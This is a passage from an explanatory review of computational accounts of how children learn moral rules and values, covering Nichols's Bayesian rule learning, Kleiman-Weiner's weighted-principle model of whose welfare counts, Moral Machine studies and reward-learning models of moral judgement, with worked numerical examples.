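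Laplace's formula also suggests that the participants were not revising an expectation built up over a lifetime. If someone already knew 200 act-based rules, learning three consequence-based ones would lower the probability that the next rule was act-based only to 201/205, or 0.98. The participants probably concluded that the rules in this experiment were unusual. That is a sensible inference and a kind of overhypothesis, but it reveals little about where their original preference came from. Evidence from much younger children, or from communities where a larger share of the rules concern outcomes, would be more informative.

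### When nobody has mentioned a rule

Most things a child could do on a given day have never been forbidden or allowed, so she needs a default rule for them. Mikhail's model includes the principle of natural liberty, which permits any act that no rule forbids. Nichols argues that children could learn this principle from how adults teach.

His explanation relies on pedagogical sampling, the idea that teachers choose examples to be helpful and that learners take this into account. If a child could do twenty things in a kitchen and only two are dangerous, a helpful parent names those two. If a visitor to a laboratory may do only two of twenty things, a helpful guide names the two that are allowed. A learner who hears prohibitions should therefore assume that everything else is allowed, and one who hears permissions should assume that everything else is forbidden.

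Participants in several experiments did this. Those who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to assume that unmentioned acts were allowed, though less so if an act might cause harm. Pedagogical sampling alone does not explain this tendency. It could be an overhypothesis formed over years of hearing mostly prohibitions. Child Trends reports that mothers often used even statements about permission to restrict their two-year-olds. The tendency could also come from the innate principle that Mikhail proposes.

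Nichols also answers Dwyer, who argued that children could not learn the difference between moral rules and conventions from scolding alone. Nichols thinks they learn it from patterns of agreement. May gives Nichols's example of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month. She can conclude that both claims are right, each for its own part of the world. Disagreement about whether cousins may marry can likewise suggest that the rule holds only for some groups, while wide agreement that stealing is wrong suggests that it holds for everyone. This seems plausible for older children, but a four-year-old may never have met anyone who disagrees about wearing pyjamas to school, so she would need some other reason to treat that rule as a convention.

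### Who writes the list of possible rules?

The toy example began with two candidate rules. Partington and colleagues also gave their model just two, one for the smaller group and one for everybody. A real child doesn't start with a list of candidate rules, and the size principle can't produce one.

Used alone, the principle favours rules that are too narrow. Suppose the child also considers a rule that covers only the three kinds of toy-breaking she has seen. This rule is smaller than the one that covers all four, so the three examples favour it by (4/3)³, or about 2.4 to 1. Partington and colleagues note that a learner who assigned the same prior to every logically possible hypothesis would always prefer the one covering only the observed cases, and so would never generalise. The learner therefore needs a prior that favours sensible rules over arbitrary ones. Exceptions cause a similar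 problem, because any exception makes a prohibition on hitting narrower, whether it is sensible, such as one for self-defence, or arbitrary, such as one for Tuesdays.

The child also needs concepts to state the candidate rules. To consider "do not cause it", she must already have some notion of an agent, a cause and a wrong, and for double effect she also needs intention. Nichols accepts that his theory does not explain where these concepts come from. Nativists can reply that he assumes much of what Mikhail's model does when it converts a story into acts, causes and intentions. They can also object that the doing/allowing distinction is easier to learn than provocation, negligence or the duty to rescue.

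Nichols's side can answer that children use most of these concepts for other purposes too. A child needs to understand causes and intentions to work out why her mother is going to the fridge. In a reply to a reader of her post, Lopez says that children plausibly have innate social and normative capacities, but that they are not restricted to morality. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears, since both sides assume that much is innate and differ over whether any of it is specifically moral.

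### Where the examples come from

The size principle also assumes that examples come at random from the cases the rule covers. Lopez says that learners expect examples to be random and representative. A teacher illustrating a rule might choose examples roughly that way, but much of what children hear is a reaction to something they have just done.

Suppose she does various things for her own reasons, and her father says whether each was wrong. The examples now come from her behaviour, not from the rule. If she causes harm and he says "wrong", both the narrow rule and the wide one predict his answer perfectly, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many times this happens. She can still learn the narrow rule if she also lets harm happen and her father plainly sees it but doesn't object. In that case the evidence is his silence, and the size of the hypotheses doesn't affect what she infers.

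Adults may also notice some violations more than others, since it is easier to see a child throw a toy than fail to rescue one. If the wide rule is true but nine in ten of the violations adults point out are cases of causing, the probability that three examples will all be cases of causing is 0.9³, or 0.73. A child who knew about this bias should therefore favour the narrow rule by only 1.4 to 1. A child who didn't know would favour it by 8 to 1 and be overconfident. Nichols could accept this as an explanation of why people draw the doing/allowing distinction, but he would find it harder to call the child's conclusion a rational response to the evidence unless the child had good reason to trust the sample.

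### Why the adults had such rules

Saying that children learn act-based rules because adults teach them does not explain why the adults had such rules. Nichols answers that act-based rules serve people's purposes well, partly because they are easy to follow and enforce. May replies that a nativist can say almost the same thing, that humans tended to adopt act-based rules because these helped large groups cooperate. The two accounts then differ mainly over when and how the benefit took effect.

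Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols have since shown experimentally how a prohibition can arise where there was none. Their first participants read that an action was unsafe for Glerks, for example that purple berries were poisonous to them. They then imagined being Glerk parents and wrote what they would tell their child. The next participants learned about the Glerks' island only from one of these messages, then wrote their own, and so on for four generations. Participants in the first study completed 368 such chains across five scenarios.

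As the messages passed down the chain, more of them became orders such as "Don't eat the purple berries", with no mention of poison. On a six-point scale, agreement that the action was forbidden averaged 3.48 among people who had only read the original text, and 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. People shortened their advice without deciding to make a rule, and their successors took the short version for a prohibition.

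Every chain began with a dangerous action, so the study explains how advice about an action can become a rule about it, but not why people have fewer rules about outcomes. Brevity may be part of the reason. "Don't eat the berries" is shorter than "make sure nobody eats the berries", and a small child can follow it.

### Learning a rule and seeing its point

*Learning social rules* accepts that people learn narrow rules from narrow examples, and that this makes sense for arbitrary rules and even for laws. It objects that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary in this way. Someone who asks what a rule is for can find that it serves its purpose badly and change it, as legislators do when they close a loophole. If an existing rule allows only men to vote, a learner who only infers the scope of existing rules will learn that rule as it stands.

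Partington and colleagues describe this kind of case as "garbage in, garbage out", and they recommend giving learners evidence that fits more inclusive rules. May doubts that adults usually change their minds this way. Attitudes to gay people in the United States changed over a few decades across many age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. May thinks an important cause was that people learned someone they already loved was gay, and could not reconcile their feelings for that person with their general view of gay people. They were resolving an inconsistency among their own beliefs rather than estimating the scope of a rule from examples.

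May also suggests that Nichols's learning mechanisms could help engineers build moral competence into machines, and that it might count against the theory if machines failed to learn moral rules under the conditions children face. The engineers' choice of examples would matter a great deal. Suppose they trained such a machine on violations they had picked because they were easy to describe. If the machine treated these as a random sample of everything the rules cover, it would infer rules that were too narrow. If it also had a principle of natural liberty, it would treat whatever the engineers had left out as permissible.

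## The view that children learn whose welfare counts, and how much

A child can't use a rule against hitting to decide whether her brother or a classmate should get the last seat on the bus when both want it. She needs some sense of how much each one's loss matters. The size principle can't give her that, because it only helps her work out how broadly a rule applies. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat trade-offs like this as central to morality. On their account, children start with a handful of relationships that can matter morally, such as being family or belonging to the same group, and learn from other people how much each one counts.

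This view has something in common with the nativists' principles and parameters, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out, except that the parameters vary by degree instead of being on or off. People who think it corrupt to hire a brother and people who think it a duty would have the same principle about kin, but the second group would give it more weight.

### Putting a number on concern

Let Rᵢ(s) be the welfare that person i gets from outcome s. Welfare can include pleasure and harm, and also things like achievement or liberty, but the model puts them all on one scale. A purely selfish person has the utility U⁰ᵢ(s) = Rᵢ(s). Someone who cares about others has a utility that contains theirs:

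U¹ᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) U⁰ᵢ + γᵢ Σ αᵢⱼ U⁰ⱼ

The sum runs over everyone except i. The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much i cares about other people in general, and αᵢⱼ sets how much i cares about person j in particular. The definition can be applied recursively. Replacing U⁰ with U¹ describes a person who also cares about the people her friends care about.

If a child had to learn a separate α for every person she met, she would have no idea how to treat a newcomer. The model therefore derives α from principles:

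αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ wₚ fₚ(i, j)

Here fₚ is 1 if principle p applies to the pair and 0 if it does not, and wₚ is the weight that i gives to that principle. The extra term φᵢⱼ stands for any personal feeling towards j that the principles don't cover. There are six principles:

- Self.
- Kin.
- In-group, meaning any shared membership that the culture treats as morally relevant, such as religion or nationality.
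- All people.
- Direct reciprocity, which covers particular people with whom i cooperates, such as friends and neighbours.
- Indirect reciprocity, which covers members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends.

The six weights add up to one, and γ is one minus the weight on self. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call a person's set of weights their moral theory.

People don't always pick the option they value most, so the model turns utilities into probabilities with a formula called the softmax rule:

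P(a) = exp(β EU(a)) / Σ exp(β EU(a′))

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum covers all the available actions. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she becomes more likely to choose the best option.

Suppose Anna puts a weight of 0.5 on self, 0.3 on kin and 0.2 on all people. She can give her brother something worth 10 to him, or give a stranger something worth 20. Her brother counts under both the kin principle and the all-people principle.

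| Option | α | Utility to Anna | Probability with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for her brother | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 | 62% |
| 20 for a stranger | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.0 | 38% |

She would be indifferent if the stranger stood to gain 25. The same weights imply that she should give up one unit of her own welfare if her brother gains more than two units, or if a stranger gains more than five.

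Psychologists already measure something very similar in adults. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* models a person's utility as her own welfare plus λ times another person's. Anna's λ is 0.5 for her brother and 0.2 for a stranger. In *A behavioral signature for quantifying the social value of interpersonal relationships*, researchers scored how much participants valued particular people they knew, and the scores predicted how participants divided money and time between those people. These findings give some reason to think that people have numbers like α in their heads, or at least behave as if they do. They don't establish whether the numbers come from six weighted principles.

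### Reading the weights from what people do

A child can't see anyone's weights, so she has to infer them from choices, which she can do with Bayes' rule. Suppose she is unsure whether a neighbour has Anna's weights or is impartial, with 0.5 on self and 0.5 on all people. The neighbour then faces Anna's choice and helps his brother. Someone with Anna's weights does this 62% of the time, and an impartial person only about 8% of the time. If both theories seemed equally likely beforehand, the neighbour is now about eight times as likely to have Anna's weights as to be impartial. If he had helped the stranger instead, the odds would have shifted less, to about 2.4 to 1 in favour of impartiality.

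In the model, the learner also expects people in the same group to have similar weights. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the group's average, and the learner estimates that average along with each person's weights. If nine neighbours each seem to give kin a weight of about 0.3, she will expect roughly 0.3 from a tenth whose choices she has never seen. If she then sees the tenth make a few choices that point to 0.1, and the uncertainty in that evidence equals the spread among the neighbours, her best estimate is halfway, at 0.2. The group average is a kind of overhypothesis, and it can represent the group's moral norm.

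Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the learner in a simulated society of 20 agents. Each agent had one relative and belonged to one of two groups. Using principles meant that the learner had to estimate only six weights per agent, instead of 380 separate values of α, one for each agent's attitude to every other agent. The learner was given each agent's relative and group, but it had to infer which agents had reciprocal relationships.

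In some of the decisions she observed, an agent could accept a loss to give someone else a larger benefit. In others, the agent chose which of two people would receive something. The amounts varied at random. Most of the decisions she saw came from her own relative and group, as they presumably do for a child.

The researchers looked at her beliefs after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. She soon had a good idea of the weights for her relative and her group, but remained quite uncertain about the weight for the other group. She quickly worked out who belonged to the wider cooperative community. She took longer to learn individual friendships and made more mistakes about them, because they were rare and knowing about one friendship is little help in predicting another.

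This result is weaker than it may sound, because the agents made their choices using the same equations and six principles that the learner assumed. The learner therefore never had to discover that people think differently. The simulation shows that the inference is possible if people make choices the way the model assumes. It gives no error rates to compare with children's, and even 500 observed decisions is a fair amount of evidence.

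Children seem to have some of the abilities this view requires. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reviews evidence that they understand by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own, and that preschoolers can infer preferences from the pattern of items someone picks. Inferring how a person weighs her cousin's welfare against her colleague's is harder, since the child also has to know that one is her cousin and the other her colleague.

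### Adopting other people's values

Knowing her neighbours' values does not give a child any of her own. Someone could study a gang's morals for years without wanting to join. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add two motives for changing one's weights, and they call the first external alignment. The learner tries to bring her weights close to those of the people she values, by maximising

−Σ αᵢ Σ (wₚ − wᵢₚ)²

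where αᵢ is how much she values person i, wₚ is her own weight on principle p, and wᵢₚ is the weight she thinks i puts on it. If the αs stay fixed, the solution is an average of other people's weights in which the people she values most count most.

A girl might value her mother at 3 and each of nine neighbours at 0.2. Her mother gives kin a weight of 0.6, and each neighbour gives them 0.3. The girl's own weight on kin should be the weighted average, (3 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.3) / 4.8, or about 0.49. If she valued her mother at only 1, it would be about 0.41, closer to the neighbours' 0.3.

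The αs change as the child learns. At first she may value only her mother, through a strong attachment φ. When she copies her mother's concern for the in-group, she begins to value the neighbours too, and so takes on a little of their morality. This repeats until her weights stop changing. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment ended up with weights close to their caregiver's, and those with a weak attachment ended up near the group average.

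Scolding therefore plays a different role here than in theories of reward. A child learns something from a reprimand about the values of the person scolding her, and she has reason to adopt those values only if she cares about that person. The same words from a stranger should have less effect. A statement such as "Family comes first!" is also evidence, in this case that the speaker puts more weight on kin than on anything else.

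People may have reasons other than love to learn from someone. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* describes a learner who gives more weight to people whose preferences probably resemble her own. That makes sense for choosing a restaurant, but it would be an odd way to acquire a first set of values, because a small child has few values to compare with anyone else's. Attachment looks like a more promising explanation of how children acquire their first values.

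Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a machine could learn in this way from the people it deals with, and could ask them about ambiguous cases to learn faster. Its builders would have to choose the first attachment, and that choice would matter a great deal because, as the researchers note, external alignment works just as well with a demagogue as with a saint.

### Changing one's principles to fit one's feelings

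Averaging can spread values through a society but cannot create new ones. If everybody puts almost no weight on outsiders, so will every average. The second motive, internal alignment, is meant to explain how people come to value those whom none of their elders valued. The learner compares how much she actually values each person, including personal feelings, with how much her principles alone say that person is worth. She then adjusts the weights to shrink the differences, by maximising

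−Σ (αᵢ − Σ wₚ fₚ(i))²

The researchers use Huckleberry Finn as an example from fiction. Huck grows attached to Jim, a runaway slave, although the morality Huck has learned gives Jim's welfare hardly any weight. To resolve this conflict, Huck has to change a principle, which will then apply to other people as well as Jim. He can't resolve it by copying Jim's values or anyone else's.

A small calculation shows how far the effects of one friendship can spread. The learner has nine other people in her group and ten outside it. The calculation leaves out kin and reciprocity and holds her weight on self at 0.5. As in the researchers' simulations, love adds 1 to how much she values someone and hatred subtracts 1.

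| Weights before (in-group, all people) | New feeling | Weights after (in-group, all people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1 | Loves one outsider | 0.3, 0.2 |
| 0, 0.5 | Loves one insider | 0, 0.5 |
| 0, 0.5 | Hates one outsider | 0.1, 0.4 |

In the first row, she now values every outsider twice as much as before, including nine people for whom she has no feelings. "All people" is the only principle that covers the friend, so she can't value the friend more without also valuing those nine people more.

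A father with a low opinion of gay people who learns that his son is gay might change his principles, decide that his son is an exception, love him less, or live with the contradiction. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention all four responses, but their equation allows only the first.

### Why some attitudes change in a generation

To study moral change, the researchers ran the society for many generations, with each generation learning from the one before. The agents began with most of their weight on kin and in-group members. In every generation, some agents formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver. The researchers set this share at 5%, 15% or 25%, or one, three or five agents in a society of 20.

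When the attachments were random, about half of them linked people in different groups. At 5%, very little changed. At 15%, the society shifted entirely to the impartial principles, "all people" and indirect reciprocity, but only over many generations. At 25%, these principles dominated after only three generations.

The results were different when agents tended to grow attached to those they met most often, who were mostly from their own group. At a rate of 5% almost nothing changed, and even at 25% the impartial weights took about ten generations to overtake the others. With internal alignment switched off, little or nothing changed at any of the three rates.

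Moral exemplars, whom the researchers modelled as people with saint-like impartial weights, had a faster but more limited effect. The society shifted at once, and it shifted further when the exemplar influenced 75% of the agents than when he influenced 25%. The shift then stopped unless later generations also looked up to the exemplar, as people do with saints whose stories they retell.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that this may be why attitudes to gay people have changed quickly in some countries while attitudes to other races and religions have changed slowly. Gay people are born into every kind of family, so many people who disapprove of them already love one, whereas families and neighbourhoods often have only one religion. May explains the change in American attitudes in much the same way, and offered his explanation as a difficulty for Nichols. This account of the history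 is still only a suggestion, because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose the rates of attachment without fitting them to any survey, and their model leaves out rival explanations such as new laws or a political campaign.

They also report a "moral ratchet", in which an impartial society did not become parochial again when it formed attachments mainly within groups. They argue that an impartial theory already values insiders, so loving one creates no inconsistency. The second row of the table shows the same result, but only because the weight on self was fixed. If the learner could take weight from herself, her weight on the in-group would rise from 0 to about 0.11. The ratchet also depends on leaving out hatred. In the third row, one bad experience with an outsider lowers the value of all ten outsiders by a fifth, and the researchers found that hatred could narrow an individual learner's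 principles. No simulation can settle whether a wider circle counts as moral progress.

A person's moral circle can be narrow for reasons other than giving little weight to outsiders' welfare. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue in *Bounded Morality* that any finite agent has to trade off the number of beings it considers against how deeply it thinks about their interactions. On that view, someone might leave strangers out of a decision because she lacks the capacity to consider them, and coming to love one of them would not increase that capacity.

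### Thirteen dilemmas per person

The closest thing to a test on real judgements uses data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. By October 2017 it had collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) fitted a related model to some of these responses in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*.

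The site had twenty kinds of character, such as an old man, a female doctor or a dog. Kim and colleagues described the characters and their situation with 18 features, including being young, being a doctor and crossing on a red light. Their model gave each respondent a weight for every feature. An outcome's value was the sum of the weights of those it saved, and the difference in value between the two outcomes determined the probability that the respondent would make the car swerve. As before, individuals' weights came from a normal distribution around a group average. This version could also learn correlations between weights, for example that someone who cares a lot about infants probably cares about pregnant women too.

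The researchers took 10,000 people who had each judged at least 13 dilemmas. From these they drew samples of between 4 and 128 people, trained the model on each person's first eight answers and had it predict the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- The first had one weight for each character, shared by all respondents.
- The second had one weight for each feature, also shared by all.
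- The third gave each respondent separate feature weights but no group, so it could learn nothing about one person from another.

The full model predicted best, and its accuracy improved as the sample grew. The third model did not improve because it could not make use of additional respondents. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves without giving percentages, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gain. They also examined 22,451 judgements by 1,727 Americans and found that people took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted probability of swerving was closer to 50%.

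These results support the idea that knowing a group helps to predict its members. They have little bearing on the six principles, because none of the characters is the respondent's sister or friend. They also don't test either kind of alignment or show how children learn, since the respondents' values were already formed.

The normal distribution is also open to question. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) compared a hierarchical Bayesian model with a neural network on simulated Moral Machine respondents. The network predicted better when moral weights were skewed, even though the Bayesian model was given the group's true average and the network used no information about individuals. But the Bayesian model always did better than a version with no prior, so even a somewhat inaccurate prior about the group was more useful than none.

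### Can duties be weights?

Anna's equation contains people and their welfare, but no promises, rights or forbidden acts. Data from the Moral Machine can help show how much this omission matters. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed about 15 million decisions between two sets of pedestrians. One of their models had only a weight for each kind of character, while another had only two rules, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for pedestrians crossing illegally.

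| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Weights and two rules | 75.6% |
| Weights, two rules and further principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up how people answered each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is the upper limit for any model that makes the same prediction for everybody. Weights on characters get most of the way to that limit, and two simple rules close a little under half of the remaining gap. Agrawal and colleagues found the further principles by looking for dilemmas where the neural network and their own model disagreed. One was that humans should always come before animals, although in a follow-up experiment, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals less often than other humans.

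Another finding is hard to explain with any model that adds up separate weights, because how much a child counted depended on who was with her. People were lenient towards children who crossed illegally alone, but less so when an adult was crossing with them.

In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues include duties by subtracting a penalty from a person's basic utility whenever her action breaks a rule she cares about. The rule can concern intentions, as double effect does. A large enough benefit can therefore outweigh a duty. Suppose Anna counts each life as 100 units of welfare and puts a penalty of 200 on pushing a man off a bridge. Her weight on herself reduces the penalty to 100, and her weight on strangers reduces each life to 10. She will probably refuse to push him for a net gain of four lives, but she should start to favour pushing him at a net gain of eleven. Many people think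 that duties give way when enough is at stake. Those who think a right can never give way would need an infinite penalty, and two such duties could not then be weighed against each other.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, raise a different problem, using the example of a trolley that will kill either your mother or 1,000 other people. With Anna's weights, the thousand are worth 400 times as much as her mother, so the model has her sacrifice her mother without hesitating. The model would favour her mother only if her weight on kin were more than 999 times her weight on all people, but then she would also rather give her brother one sweet than give a stranger 900. Many people would find the trolley choice agonising, but the model can only represent doubt as a near tie. Flanigan and Si distinguish this conflict from indifference, as when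 the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A softmax rule represents both as something like a coin toss.

They also point out that some values can't be applied one case at a time. A person may want self-driving cars to avoid putting most of the harm on one minority. Whether a particular swerve is acceptable then depends on what the cars do elsewhere, so weighting the people affected by that swerve can't capture this value.

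The list of principles is also open to challenge. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues picked the six by hand and leave open whether children are born sensitive to them or learn them from something more abstract. *Why Motive Matters* lists other cues that affect how much we value someone, including how formidable or attractive they are and, above all, how much they seem to value us. Reciprocity partly covers the last of these. Attractiveness is hardly a moral principle, but a child watching adults has no labels to separate their moral preferences from the rest.

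Finally, the weights are the same in every situation, which the researchers acknowledge is wrong. A mother may put her own child first at home, but when she chaperones a school trip she owes the same care to all the children. To get this right, a learner would need to know a rule for which weights go with which role.

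## The view that moral judgement grows from reward learning and innate social drives

In Kleiman-Weiner's model, a child learns right from wrong by working out what other people value. She could also learn from the consequences of her actions. When she pushes her brother, he cries and her father gets angry, and after a few such episodes pushing feels wrong before she has thought about the result. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions, gets rewards or punishments, and comes to prefer the actions that were rewarded. On this account, the child needs no moral rules at birth, but her brother's tears must be unpleasant to her. Some researchers think a few innate social drives make them unpleasant.

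### Stored values and predicted outcomes

A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each kind of situation, and corrects it after every try:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the stored value, r is the reward that followed, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The prediction error, r − V, is how much better or worse things went than expected. Suppose pushing always brings a reward of −10, α is 0.3, and V starts at 0.

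| Push | V before | Prediction error | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 | −3.0 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −7.0 | −5.1 |
| 3 | −5.1 | −4.9 | −6.6 |
| 4 | −6.6 | −3.4 | −7.6 |

This kind of learning needs very little memory because it only has to keep the latest value. But that value doesn't record why pushing is bad. Psychologists have trained rats to press a lever for food, let them eat until they wanted no more, and then put them back with the lever. Under some conditions, the rats kept pressing.

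A model-based learner keeps track of what leads to what, and uses this to predict the outcome of each action and judge how valuable that outcome would be. A model-based rat with a full stomach would therefore not press a lever for food. This takes more computation, because the number of possible futures grows quickly, but the learner can change its behaviour as soon as circumstances change.

### Why pushing feels wrong even when it saves lives

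The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed in 2013 that both model-based and model-free learning contribute to moral judgement. In the footbridge dilemma, model-based learning favours pushing the man, since one death is better than five. But model-free learning gives pushing a strongly negative value because pushing people has nearly always ended badly, while pulling a switch has no such history.

Suppose a person combines the two by giving predicted outcomes a weight of 0.4 and stored values a weight of 0.6. Suppose also that each death has a value of −2 and that pushing has the stored value from the table above, −7.6.

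| Option | Predicted outcome | Stored value | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the switch | −2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Push the man | −2 | −7.6 | −5.4 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −4.0 |

She would pull the switch but refuse to push. If seven people were on the track, doing nothing would have a value of −5.6 and she would push. The stored value works much like the penalty for breaking a duty in Kleiman-Weiner's equations, except that its size is learned from experience.

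Hardly anyone has pushed a man off a bridge, so it is unclear how people could have learned a stored value for doing it. Cushman answers that the value may belong to pushing people in general, which small children do a great deal, and that people can also acquire such values by watching or listening to others. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, mention that many people find it distressing even to shoot someone with a fake gun, though someone who only predicted outcomes would have no reason to mind.

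Cushman extends the idea to the two distinctions that Mikhail and Nichols studied. Stored values attach mainly to actions, so letting someone die provokes a weaker reaction than killing him. To explain the distinction between means and side effects, Cushman suggests that people also store values for the steps in their plans. "Harm this person" is a step that has usually gone badly, while "divert the train" is not. Someone who uses a man to stop a train has to make harming him a step in the plan, but someone who merely foresees his death does not.

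This explanation of double effect requires something like Mikhail's converter, so that people can recognise their own plan as harming a person even when it consists of throwing a switch. It doesn't require an innate rule or an inference about the scope of a rule. Cushman predicts that people will judge it worse to push someone with the hands than with the buttocks, since using the hands is a typical way to hurt people, whereas both would count as battery under Mikhail's rules.

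### Learning to spare a stranger pain

Lockwood and colleagues tested how people learn to avoid hurting someone else. In each round, participants chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other picture's zone about 30%. In the zone, they chose between two more pictures, and the outcome was either an electric shock or no shock. The chance of a shock drifted, so they had to keep learning. In some blocks the shocks counted towards the participant's own total, and in others towards a stranger's. At the end, the participant and the stranger each received a tenth of the shocks on their own total.

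The two kinds of learning lead to different choices after a rare transition. Suppose you choose the first picture, land in the zone it rarely leads to and get a shock. A model-free learner avoids the first picture next time, but a model-based learner chooses it again because it usually leads to the other zone.

The analysis covered 36 people and 9,792 choices. People used both kinds of learning, but the average weight on model-based learning was 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. Most of the difference arose because people were quicker to abandon a choice after it had hurt the stranger, even if the shock had followed a rare transition. They took just as long to decide for the stranger as for themselves, which counts against the idea that they were paying less attention.

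Lockwood and colleagues suggest that avoiding harm to others matters so much in social life that people may be predisposed to make it a habit quickly, as they are to learn a fear of snakes. This would be an evolved bias, but the experiment's evidence for it is a modest difference in a small sample. The participants also already knew that shocking a stranger was bad and were learning which pictures led to the shocks, so the experiment can't show how people come to think that hurting others is wrong.

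### Learning when to follow a rule

People can also learn how to make moral decisions. Someone who tells a painful truth and sees it end well may rely more on the rule against lying next time. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of learning, with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs against benefits favoured the other. They saw the outcome of each decision before making the next.

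Participants moved towards whichever strategy had produced better consequences. Maier and colleagues concluded from computational models of these choices that many participants had learned about the strategies in general, not just about particular acts. The learning carried over to decisions about donating real money and to moral convictions outside the experiment. An earlier version of the work, *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making* (2024), describes the design for 387 participants. In one condition, cost-benefit decisions always ended well and rule-based ones always ended badly, and in the other the outcomes were reversed. Participants' answers to a standard questionnaire on utilitarianism shifted accordingly, without their noticing.

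If 13 outcomes can do this, some disagreement between people who trust rules and people who trust calculation may come from how well each method has happened to work out for them. Real life seldom gives such consistent feedback, so the effect is probably slower outside the laboratory. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Falk Lieder, adds that participants came to rely on the strategy whose consequences they judged morally better. So they already had a standard for judging consequences, and the experiments don't explain where they got it.

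Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, asked which kind of learning people use when they choose a strategy. They designed a two-step trolley problem in which a wagon full of explosives and pathogens approaches a junction, and the participant can send it left or right. A reservoir is on the left, where an explosion would give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of them. A colleague is on the right, working on a track that the railway has closed. Sending the wagon left follows the rules, but sending it right halves the expected deaths from two to one. In 30% of rounds, a computer error sent the wagon the other way. On either track, there was a chance that nobody would be harmed.

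The analysis included 130 people, who each made 125 choices. The table shows how often they repeated their previous choice.

| What happened in the last round | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wagon went where they sent it | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Computer error sent it the other way | 88.6% | 88.7% |

A purely model-free learner would show the same gap in both rows. A purely model-based learner would show the opposite gap in the second row, because a good outcome after an error is a reason to choose the other track next time. The second row shows no gap, which fits a mixture in which the two tendencies cancel out. When Tahmasebi and colleagues fitted such a mixture to each person's choices, the average weight on model-based learning was 45%.

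A simpler possible explanation for the same results is that participants disregarded any outcome that followed a computer error, because they hadn't caused it. The effect of outcomes was also small, as people repeated their choice nearly nine times out of ten regardless of the outcome. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have learned about a particular track or key instead of a moral strategy, and are working on versions with a different dilemma in each round.

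### Learning from other people's judgements

A child sees few of the consequences of her own actions, but she constantly sees what other people approve of. A model of reward learning can include other people's judgements in two simple ways. In decision biasing, these judgements influence a choice without changing the learner's stored values. In value shaping, they change the stored values, as a reward would.

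Decision biasing and value shaping differ in how long they predict social influence will last. Suppose someone who is equally inclined to follow a rule and to break it for a good cause hears that most people follow it. Either process might raise her chance of following the rule from 50% to 70%. Once she has no information about other people, decision biasing predicts a return to 50%, while value shaping predicts that she will stay near 70% until new experience changes the value. Calcott and Cushman (2025), in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, compared the two models with people's moral decisions after they had learned how others judged. The changes persisted, and value shaping accounted for them better.

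Bad examples may change people less deeply than this suggests. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) had people play a cheating game among honest players and among dishonest ones. Participants cheated more when the other players were dishonest, but honest players did not make them cheat less. Benistant and colleagues conclude that watching dishonest people biases how someone values cheating without altering their established preferences. Perhaps advice on a hard dilemma affects people more deeply than an excuse to do something they already think is wrong, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this. Other people's reactions are also evidence of which norms a community enforces, but neither model uses them that way.

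### Learning whose welfare counts

Kleiman-Weiner's child gets the weights she puts on other people's welfare by copying people she loves and by fitting her principles to her feelings. Spiteri, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *A computational theory of learning moral weights*, propose that rewards set them instead. When someone takes a stranger's interests into account and the result is better than she expected, her weight on strangers goes up, and when it is worse the weight goes down. In simplified form:

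w ← w + α(r − expected r)

Suppose a buyer puts a weight of 0.20 on strangers and has a learning rate of 0.1. She treats a seller fairly, expecting a benefit of 1.0, and gets 1.5. The weight rises to 0.25. If the next seller takes her money and sends nothing, leaving her with −1.0, the weight drops to 0.05.

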